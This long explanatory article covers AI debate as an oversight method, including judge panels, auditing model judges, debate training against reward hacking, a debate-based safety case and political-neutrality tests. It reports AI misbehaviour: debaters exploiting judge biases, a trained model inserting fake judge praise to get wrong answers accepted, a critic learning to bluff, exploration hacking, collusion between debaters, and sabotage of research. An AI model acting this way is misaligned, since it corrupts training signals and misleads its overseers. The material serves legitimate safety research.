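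Researchers call this judge hacking. In a 2026 paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk. The risk is greater when the debaters choose which part of an argument to dispute, as Alice and Bob did with the prime numbers. A dishonest debater could then steer the dispute towards the kind of claim the judge tends to get wrong.

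A jury helps if its members have different weaknesses. If one of three jurors trusts precise statistics, another trusts long speeches and the third trusts whoever speaks last, an invented statistic wins only one vote. If the jurors are copies of one model, the same trick wins all three. Jurors from different companies fall somewhere in between because their errors partly overlap. A debater could combine several tricks in one speech, but each trick gives the opponent something else to expose.

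The debaters in Carro's experiment had not been trained against these judges, so the experiment measured how the judges did against ordinary persuasion. A debater trained to persuade these judges might do much better.

### Let several people vote

To see what a panel of people would have decided, the researchers sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members never met, so the researchers combined their individual answers. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before they read the debate and 62.5 percent after.

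They also tried confidence-weighted voting, which weights each vote by the voter's stated confidence. If two people choose six months with confidence 40 each and a third chooses nine months with confidence 90, nine months wins by 90 to 80. With this method, the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest final score of any method with human judges. But that was only two more groups than simple voting got right, 47 of 72 against 45.

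Voting also makes the effect of the debate look larger than it was. If three people are each right 48 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 47 percent of the time. If debate raises each of them to 59 percent, the majority rises to 63 percent, so an 11-point improvement in the individuals becomes a 16-point improvement in the vote. The panel's final 62.5 percent is almost exactly what three independent voters would achieve if each were right 59 percent of the time.

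People were right more often when they were confident. Among those who judged alone or in the groups that later held discussions, 61 percent of verdicts after the debate were right. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of verdicts reached that level. The founder could accept a panel's confident verdicts and look for more evidence on the rest.

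Discussing the debate with one another didn't make judges more accurate. In one condition, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If the founder asks three colleagues to judge, she should collect their votes before they discuss the debate.

### Let several models vote or confer

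Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven model judges and planted a correct general belief in some members and a false one in the others. Each debate went to one panel with a correct majority and another with a false majority, so the panels' overall accuracy started near 50 percent by design.

No panel design significantly improved accuracy from the first answers to the final ones. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5 to 53.8 percent with simple voting and from 52.5 to 55.3 percent with confidence weighting. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The vote mostly matched the majority's initial belief. Panels that started with a correct majority were right 95 percent of the time after the debate, compared with 12 percent for panels that started with a wrong majority.

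When the researchers required three copies of the judge to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 percent after the debate to 44.0 percent after the discussion.

When the judges could discuss the case without having to agree, those in the minority often switched sides. The table shows how often they did so when their planted belief was correct and when it was wrong.

| Panel | Correct minority gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority adopted the right answer |
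|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, while in mixed panels mistaken minorities gave way more often. With three judges, these differences could be chance, but with seven, the contrast between the two kinds of panel was highly significant. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, after the debate itself had lowered it by three points.

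This is some of the better evidence that different models can correct one another, but the judges in mixed panels also had different demographic profiles in their prompts, so the benefit may come from the profiles, the models or both. The researchers also didn't test voting in mixed panels, so nobody knows whether discussion would have beaten simply counting their votes.

### Panels that grade answers

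Developers also use model judges to compare chatbots' answers and to provide rewards for training, and have tried replacing the single judge with a group. Verga and colleagues published an early example in 2024. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models Through Iterative Debates* (Bandi and Harrasse, 2024) describes a version modelled on a courtroom. Each answer has one advocate. A judge scores the advocates' arguments and gives them feedback for up to four rounds, stopping early if it favours the same side twice in a row. Five jurors with different backgrounds follow the exchange and then vote.

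Bandi and Harrasse also propose giving each answer three advocates, and prove, under their assumptions, that this widens the gap between the two answers' scores. They don't prove that the better answer will score higher, so if a biased judge gives the worse answer the higher score, the wider gap makes that mistake look more certain.

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more judges mean less bias. In each debate, a judge scored two answers, a critic whose prompt encouraged disagreement replied, and the judge could revise its scores. The researchers checked whether the final verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers, made one answer longer without improving it, said that most people preferred one of them, or asked for independent reasoning first.

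The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same on 480 comparisons. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, first alone and then after one exchange with a critic.

| Change | Judge alone | Critic is a copy | Critic is DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 77.2% | 69.6% | 59.4% |
| One answer lengthened | 73.6% | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| "Most people prefer this one" | 72.8% | 68.7% | 64.2% |
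| Reasoning first | 79.5% | 72.3% | 64.4% |

The critic made the judge less consistent in every case, and DeepSeek-V3 as the critic reduced consistency more than a copy of the judge did. Most of the change came in the first exchange, and later rounds didn't undo it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies the judge's biases.

Some of those changes may instead reflect instability, since the judge might also have changed its verdict if the researchers had rerun the same debate. A change after independent reasoning could even be an improvement.

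They had better results with a meta-judge, a model that reads the independent verdicts of several judges. It was about as biased as a single judge when it picked the best of those verdicts, but less biased when it wrote its own after reading them. The "Chairman" in Karpathy's LLM Council does something close to the latter. The results also fit those from Carro's panels of copies, where independent votes did better than a forced consensus. The comparison isn't entirely fair to debate, though, since nobody told the meta-judge's panel to disagree.

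Ma and colleagues also added a model that they had altered so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. This reduced the bias in debates, more so in later rounds, but made little difference to the meta-judge.

### Audit the judge before relying on it

The founder can test a judge on questions similar to hers that she already knows the answers to. Suppose she has records of 40 past sales. For each one, she writes down how long the contract took to sign and a plausible wrong figure, then has two models use the emails to argue for one figure each. The judge answers once before the debate and once after it, in a new chat each time, and never sees the outcome.

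She should count both the wrong answers that debate corrects and the right answers it overturns. If it corrects six and overturns two, the judge's accuracy rises by ten points, but that is weak evidence that debate helps. If debate had no real effect, eight changes would split at least that unevenly about 29 percent of the time. With 18 corrections and six reversals, the ratio is the same, but the chance falls to about 2 percent.

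She can then look for habits by changing something that shouldn't matter. She also needs a run with no change, for comparison. The table shows what she might find for two judges.

| Change | Judge A: verdicts that change, out of 40 | Judge B: verdicts that change, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| Speeches in the opposite order | 14 | 10 |
| Losing speech made longer | 4 | 9 |
| "Most experts chose the other answer" | 5 | 18 |

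Judge A is sensitive to order, so she should always average its verdicts over both orders. Judge B is less stable in general and tends to side with the majority opinion. It could still be useful if she gets each verdict more than once and never tells it what anyone else thinks.

An audit should also include a debater that cheats. She can have the side with the wrong figure invent a quotation from an email or cite a study that doesn't exist, and see whether the judge checks. If the judge accepts the invented quotation, she should have software check every quotation before the judge reads the speeches.

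The judge may also be unnecessary. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato use "judge effect" for the difference between running a legal debate with advocates alone and adding a judge model. The founder can make a similar comparison by asking each debater for its answer in a new chat, with the same emails and no assigned side. If those answers are right as often as the judge's verdicts, she can leave the judge out.

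If she plans to judge the debate herself, she should take the same test, preferably on sales a colleague handled. She should write down her answer and her confidence in it before reading each debate. If she finds that she rarely changes her mind about deals she hoped would close quickly, a colleague with no stake in the decision should judge instead.

With only a dozen past sales, she can't estimate anyone's accuracy well. She can still check for habits on her actual question, because that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

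## Train a model against an opponent

If an invented quotation fools the founder's judge, she gets one bad verdict. The same mistake does more damage when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards to train a chatbot, because the chatbot learns to invent more quotations.

### From verdict to reward

RLAIF works much like RLHF, but the reward comes from a judge model, which developers usually leave unchanged. The model being trained writes several answers to a question, and each answer's reward can be the share of the judge's votes in its favour.

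Developers can train a model against an opponent without an answer key, so they can use it for tasks that no simple program can grade, such as open-ended research or summaries of long documents. But training only adjusts the model to raise its reward, and the reward can rise without the answers getting better.

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, and its judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.66. If the model became right 70 percent of the time, the reward would rise to 0.72. Now suppose the judge accepts 95 percent of all answers that claim to follow from a well-known theorem. A model that adds this claim to every answer earns an average of 0.95. Right and wrong answers then earn the same reward, so training no longer favours the right ones. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's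 mistakes instead of doing the task well.

The opponent is a critic that reads the answer and explains to the judge what is wrong with it before the judge votes. If a share *r* of the votes go to the answer, its writer gets a reward of *r* and the critic gets 1 − *r*. With six votes out of eight, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The critic therefore gains by pointing out that the theorem doesn't apply, and the trick stops working if the judge can follow the objection. The critic also learns during training, so it can adapt to new tricks, which an unchanging judge can't do.

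| Training method | Reward for the answer | Reward for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Judge's votes for it, *r* | No opponent |
| RLAIF with a critic | Judge's votes for it, *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Debate with assigned sides | Judge's confidence in it | Judge's confidence in the other answer |
| Answer key | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | No opponent |

### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested the critic on competition maths problems with known answers, so the researchers could see when the judge was approving wrong solutions. Only one training run used those answers, as the reward, to give a rough upper limit.

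The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved about 66 percent of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. This setup imitates a future in which a company's previous model judges its next one.

One model played both debaters. It wrote a solution as Alice, then read that solution as Bob and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In some runs Alice then wrote a rebuttal, which earned the same reward as her solution. Both debaters could reason in private before writing. The judge read the exchange and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right.

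#### How they measured hacking

The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key throughout training, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when the verdicts always match the key and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Let *TP* and *FP* be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and *FN* and *TN* the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. The MCC is

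(*TP*·*TN* − *FP*·*FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 72 percent, and the MCC is 0.61. Later in training, 70 are still right, but the judge accepts 68 of them and 27 of the wrong ones. Its approval rate has risen to 95 percent, while the MCC has dropped to 0.15. The MCC would also fall if Bob persuaded the judge to reject nearly everything.

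#### What happened

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
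| Answer key | 77.3% |

Bob raised the peak by 2.1 points, which is 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The 45 percent describes the rise in the peak, not the reduction in reward hacking. For reward hacking, the paper plots the judge's MCC over training and doesn't summarize the change in a single number.

The small gain at the peak also matters less than how accuracy changed afterwards. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

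Some of the hacking was crude. When Alice trained without Bob, about 90 percent of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob by 30 percent of the way through training. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a secretary's pile over the day, in order, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch. Her solution included made-up comments in which Bob found no flaws and the judge praised her logic, and the real judge accepted it.

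Alice didn't develop this habit when Bob was there, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, she gave a minimum that no positive numbers could produce. Bob pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against her.

#### Could slower training explain it?

The comparison is based on three runs without Bob and four with him. The paper gives a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but the researchers acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

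Alice also learned more slowly in the debates, because the researchers made each update a quarter of the usual size to keep training stable and used only half of each batch to train her solutions. This could explain some of the delay in hacking. But Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through, which left plenty of time for hacking to appear. A run without Bob at the same slow rate would be a better test of Bob's effect.

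#### Weaker judges and other variants

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Without an opponent, Alice hacked this judge sooner than the normal one. A critique slowed the hacking, and a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, Alice became almost as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a critique. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. An extra round seems to help when the judge can't solve the problem itself, but the debaters argued poorly, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice replying in capitals with accusations of her own.

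In another test, the prompt told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. Alice learned to ignore the instruction during training, and her accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level. That is encouraging, but training a model to ignore a prompt is probably easier than training it out of a dishonest habit it has already learned.

Two simpler remedies failed. Alice hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

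Training on a fifth of the problems also made hacking start sooner. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, training on a few questions with a judge that is easy to fool could teach a model a trick it uses everywhere.

### The critic learns to cheat too

Bob's prompt told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, and he quibbled about the wording of problems when he had no stronger objection.

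Before the researchers added word limits, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers now think that critics will exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restrains them. Word limits worked here, but they may also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

Wells, Velja and colleagues reported a similar problem in a 2026 research note, which DeepMind's researchers discuss. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve problems from MATH, a maths test, and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The model could already solve most of these problems, which may be why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. That makes their result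 harder to apply to a model that reasons without such a limit on problems it finds difficult.

Solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic's bluster lowers the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90 to 40 percent, and of wrong answers from 40 to 10. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so training still favours right answers.

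The DeepMind team will tolerate a dishonest Bob as long as his attacks improve Alice's first answer. In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they explain that after training they keep only that first answer and discard the rest of the debate. If the founder used a chatbot trained this way, she would get one answer from one model, with no debate to read.

Developers could instead reward the critic only for faults that an outside check confirms. In *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026), the critic names one requirement that an answer probably fails, such as a test case for a program. The critic gets the reward if the answer fails the check, and the writer gets it if the answer passes, so the critic gains nothing by naming a false fault. *RLAC* reports more accurate text and more correct programs, but the method needs a way to run the check. A check could test a claim about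 the founder's past sales more easily than her decision to move upmarket.

### How much does refutation add?

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters two years before the DeepMind experiment. Copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One copy defended the right answer and the other defended a tempting wrong one. Training rewarded each copy according to the judge's confidence in its side.

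The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. They avoided the ordinary version partly because it agreed with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent. It also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, even though the researchers never rewarded the debaters for that. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge made the consultant more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultant mostly repeated itself.

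Arnesen and colleagues also varied what the judge read. The table shows its average accuracy across the versions of the models saved during training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, with replies | 77% |

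Seven of the nine points by which debate beat a single consultant came from hearing a case for both answers and comparing them. The other two could come from the replies or from the debaters' different training. Debates in which each side gave one speech and could not reply were as accurate as debates with two speeches per side.

So this experiment offers little support for the idea that debaters help by refuting each other. An opponent may instead have helped by making unsupported claims look weak next to a quotation. Because the researchers assigned the answers, they measured only whether the judge chose better, not whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate, which DeepMind later tested.

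### The opponents were copies

Alice and Bob were the same model, and every update changed both of them. The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained were also copies of one model. Any gain in these experiments therefore came without a partner that had different training data or blind spots. DeepMind's results support the claim that rewarding a model for finding faults can limit reward hacking, at least in maths. But Alice, Bob and the judge were all Gemini models, so the results are very weak evidence on whether a model from another company would correct Gemini's biases.

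DeepMind's researchers tried critics that stayed fixed while Alice trained. In these preliminary runs, debate did no better than RLAIF, and sometimes worse. This suggests that the critic has to keep learning, because Alice can learn to get past a fixed critic just as she learns to get past a fixed judge. It doesn't rule out a benefit from a different company's model. Wu and colleagues also found that critics trained alongside the writer did better than fixed ones.

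This may be why a fixed critic looked better in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Nobody trained a model on the judge's verdicts there, so the solver couldn't learn the critic's weaknesses.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training without changing the model. Their method samples many solutions and critiques, and looks for solutions that still score well after the most damaging critiques. Suppose the judge scores one solution 0.8 after the first critique and 0.2 after the second, and scores another solution 0.5 after either. The first solution could win if the judge saw only the milder critique, but the second wins when the judge compares their lowest scores.

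According to DeepMind's researchers, Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimising the critic through self-play added little. That seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that the critic must train too, but sampling may miss much of what a trained critic does. Sampling only finds critiques that the model was already fairly likely to write, while training can gradually produce ones it would almost never have written, including better objections and better tricks.

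### When could debate training justify trust?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a model that does AI research inside the company that built it. The model works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They want to rule out sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

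Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play so well that neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both play that well, the model makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because developers keep judging the model's work and training it on the verdicts.
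4. The model can't cause a disaster with so few mistakes.

The first claim could fail if a model deliberately avoided a strong counterargument throughout training so that the updates never reinforced that argument. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting it but no reliable method. The two debaters could also collude. DeepMind's researchers warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, so developers would have to start with a model that isn't already inclined to cooperate with its copy against the judge.

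A model can also stop improving long before it plays as well as it could. Bob seems to have stopped about a quarter of the way through DeepMind's training. When the researchers rewarded him directly for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do so reasonably well. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved slowly. He may have detected errors but been unable to convince the judge of them.

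For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues use prover-estimator debate to deal with arguments whose flaw neither side can find, so they also rely on its stability assumption. They need accurate human verdicts for the judge to imitate, because the debaters could exploit any bias that most people share. They also want honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters, whereas Bob learned to bluff.

DeepMind's debate-trained model still got about a quarter of the held-back problems wrong. Most of those errors were probably failures of skill, since training on the answer key raised accuracy by less than three percentage points more than debate training did. But the safety case depends on a low error rate whatever the cause, and a maths test doesn't measure the rate for research papers.

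The third claim requires training to continue for as long as people use the model. The DeepMind experiment didn't test this, because its held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

The fourth claim depends on how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1 percent of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average is one bad action per run, but a model that took none in 19 runs and 20 in the next would have the same average. Sabotage could therefore succeed in one run out of 20 at this error rate. Guaranteeing that it succeeds in fewer than one run in 1,000 would require an error rate more than 50 times lower. Buhl and colleagues add another safeguard: a separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every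 time.

If a single bad action could be disastrous, the third and fourth claims no longer hold. Even for the safer setting, Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They also limit it to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect people's verdicts to be less biased.

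## Use debate on questions with no agreed answer

Many of the questions on which people want a neutral AI involve value judgements. Suppose a city is deciding whether to cap rents, and everyone accepts the forecast that a cap would save current tenants $100 a month and reduce the number of new flats by a tenth. People could still disagree in a way that no further fact would settle, because some care more about tenants who might lose their homes and others care more about people still looking for one.

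Part of the founder's question is like this. She can use better figures to find out how long large companies take to sign a contract, but not whether she wants to spend the next five years selling to them.

When a question has no right answer, researchers can't measure accuracy. If a debate changes a judge's mind about rent caps, nobody can say whether it corrected the judge or misled it. Researchers instead measure equal treatment (whether a model does as good a job for one side as for the other), approval (whether people on each side find the answer fair), and stability (whether a model keeps its position when someone argues with it). A model could pass any one of these tests and still be useless or unfair. For example, a model that refuses every political question treats all sides equally, and one that always backs the same party is stable.

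### Ask both sides whether the answer is fair

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, proposes a standard he calls maximum equal approval. Under it, a model asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would approve of, with the same percentage approving on each side. People approve if they think the answer fairly includes their view, even if it also includes views they disagree with.

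Suppose researchers show three answers about rent caps to 200 supporters and 200 opponents.

| Answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| A: mostly the case for a cap | 96% | 52% |
| B: short and vague | 55% | 55% |
| C: both cases, with evidence | 74% | 71% |

Answer A has the highest average approval, but only because supporters like it so much. Answer B is the only one with exactly equal approval, but both sides rate C higher. C best fits Stray's aim, which is the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. A survey of this size also can't distinguish the gap between 74 and 71 percent from zero.

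Stray rejects two simpler standards. Truthfulness isn't enough, because a model can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. Developers also shouldn't train a model to leave people's opinions unchanged, since that would reward it for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever someone was about to change their mind.

Opinions do change, though. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which people discussed politics with several models. The conversations raised the share who said they would vote for Biden by up to two percentage points. The models' instructions didn't tell them to persuade anyone, but did ask them to include their own "subjective thoughts".

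The weakness of Stray's standard is that it rewards an answer for including people's views, whether or not they are true. If one side's case depends on a false claim, an answer that says so may lose that side's approval. Stray offers the standard as a default for when nobody has more specific knowledge, and admits it won't always give an ideal result. Someone also has to decide what the sides are. Surveying only tenants and landlords might lead to a different answer than also surveying people who hope to move to the city.

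### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no answer can be completely neutral. A moderate view between left and right is a political position too. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. In a city without a rent cap, for example, silence favours landlords. Even if a model were neutral, nobody could confirm it, because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hard to know.

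They also give technical reasons. Models learn from text and ratings that reflect the biases of the people who produced them. A model's output also involves chance, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. For a single question, a model can refuse to answer, give related information instead, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. A developer can also make a whole system give roughly the same answers whatever background information comes with the question, match users with a model that shares their leaning, or disclose which way the system leans. The eighth way is to have a range of biases across all the AI systems available.

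All of these have drawbacks. Suppose someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model avoids the question by saying that the current share is 30 percent. The statement may be true, but a reader could take it as an endorsement of 30 percent.

A debate between two models is closest to the approach of presenting all reasonable views. Fisher and colleagues rate that approach highly for usefulness, fairness and the user's freedom to choose, but poorly for safety and clarity. They give the same ratings to a range of differently biased models. Presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a long answer can overwhelm the reader. This approach can also make a weak view look as credible as a strong one, a problem known as "both-sidesism". Debate could make this worse, because each debater tries to make its assigned side look as strong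 as possible.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI score their models

Both companies publish tests of political bias that they designed themselves. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair asked for the same kind of help for opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for one party's healthcare policy and another for its rival's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two responses were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

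| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. The test conditions weren't identical, since the Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their makers' standing instructions and the other two ran without any. The test also covered mainly American politics. It used only one reply per conversation, so it didn't measure whether a model stays even-handed through a longer argument.

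Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 percent of the pairs they both graded. Human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar test. But the two AI graders could share mistakes, and they sometimes applied different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders differed most on Llama 4, which had the lowest score.

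OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Answers counted as biased if they dismissed the user's view, amplified it, stated political opinions as the model's own, covered one side better than the other, or refused without good reason. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 had about 30 percent less bias than its earlier models. Emotionally charged questions caused the most bias, and those from a liberal angle caused more than those from a conservative one.

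OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones.

The companies reported these results themselves and have reasons to want good ones. Fortune (2025) points out that Anthropic published its scores while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder notes that OpenAI's framework reflects the company's internal definitions. The models tested are all about a year old or older. Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.8 says the model acknowledges opposing views in political discussions substantially more often than Opus 4.7 did, but that result is also self-reported.

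Most of Anthropic's test covers the debater's job, so a high score would show the founder that a model can write two good cases. A model that argues both sides fairly may still favour one side as a judge.

### Neutral answers, one-sided verdicts

Radharapu and colleagues tested the same models as writers, judges and debaters. Their questions included moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. When they had data on people's answers, they generally left out questions on which more than 70 percent of people agreed.

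The researchers first asked each model directly whether it agreed, disagreed or found the matter debatable. Then another copy of the model wrote a case of up to 100 words for each side, and the model picked the better one or declared a tie. In the debates, two copies argued for three rounds, and a third picked the winner or declared a tie. The table shows how far each model's rate of neutral answers on the controversial questions fell, in percentage points, compared with asking it directly.

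| Model | Judging two short cases | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −84 | −75 |
| GPT-4o | −79 | −58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −90 | −71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −96 | −35 |
| Mistral 7B | −87 | −59 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the neutrality of models' direct answers may be a facade. When acting as judges, the models took sides on questions they had called debatable. For example, they recommended vegetarianism, and they recommended watching sport on television over going to the game.

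Their results support debate more than that conclusion suggests. Debates produced fewer neutral verdicts than direct answers, but in 33 of the 35 combinations of model and question type, they produced more than judging two short cases did. So most of the drop in neutral verdicts seems to come from asking for a winner. The two kinds of judging used different prompts, though, which may explain part of the gap between them.

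A judge can also prefer the case for rent caps because it is better written and still think the question is open. The models' instructions for comparing two cases listed qualities to consider, such as relevance, accuracy and depth. The founder should therefore ask separately which case is better and whether it settles the question. She should also offer "neither" as an answer, because GPT-4o often picked a side when the researchers didn't mention a neutral option.

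#### The judge matters more than the debaters

Radharapu and colleagues also had every model judge debates between copies of every other model. Whichever model was arguing, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11 percent of debates and the small Llama in 62 to 65 percent. Changing the judge could shift the tie rate by more than 50 points, compared with at most 7 for changing the debaters under the same judge.

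They take this as a sign that judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters say. But a tie rate doesn't show which side won the other debates, so a judge's tie rate could stay the same even if the arguments changed its decisions. A judge that declares many ties also isn't necessarily fair. The small Llama may have had trouble telling the cases apart.

The test also treats some questions as more open than they are. One is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such a question belongs in the test.

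### Do the models change their minds?

Agreement at the end of a debate doesn't prove that any model was persuaded. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates whether models report agreeing from the answers they hold. The experiment used 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Each model chose an answer privately and then debated in a group of two or three. The groups were made up of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or Terra and models from two other developers.

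Before each reply, Qian told the model to seek common ground, told it to test the other's position hard, or gave no instruction about tone. Models told to seek common ground reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the group. Models told to test the other's position hard reported strong agreement in 10 to 19 percent. Yet 92.2 to 96.6 percent of final choices matched the initial ones.

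Fierce disagreement in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that the models hold different views. Under the hostile instruction, pairs of copies mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement. Pairs of models from different developers openly disagreed in 44 percent of replies, compared with 12 percent for copies, but they changed their answers about as rarely as the copies did.

Qian also secretly told one model in some pairs to oppose whatever the other had just argued. The share of replies in which the other model strongly agreed fell from 50 to 6 percent, but the share of cases in which it changed its answer rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 percent. The opposition led one model, Qwen3.8-27B, to endorse the wording of its earlier position less firmly while keeping the same answer.

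This looks very different from the conformity that other researchers found on factual questions, but in many of Qian's debates the models may have had little to disagree about. Even without an instruction about tone, models strongly agreed with most of the messages they received. In one published exchange about university education, both models started with the same answer and argued only about the reasons for it.

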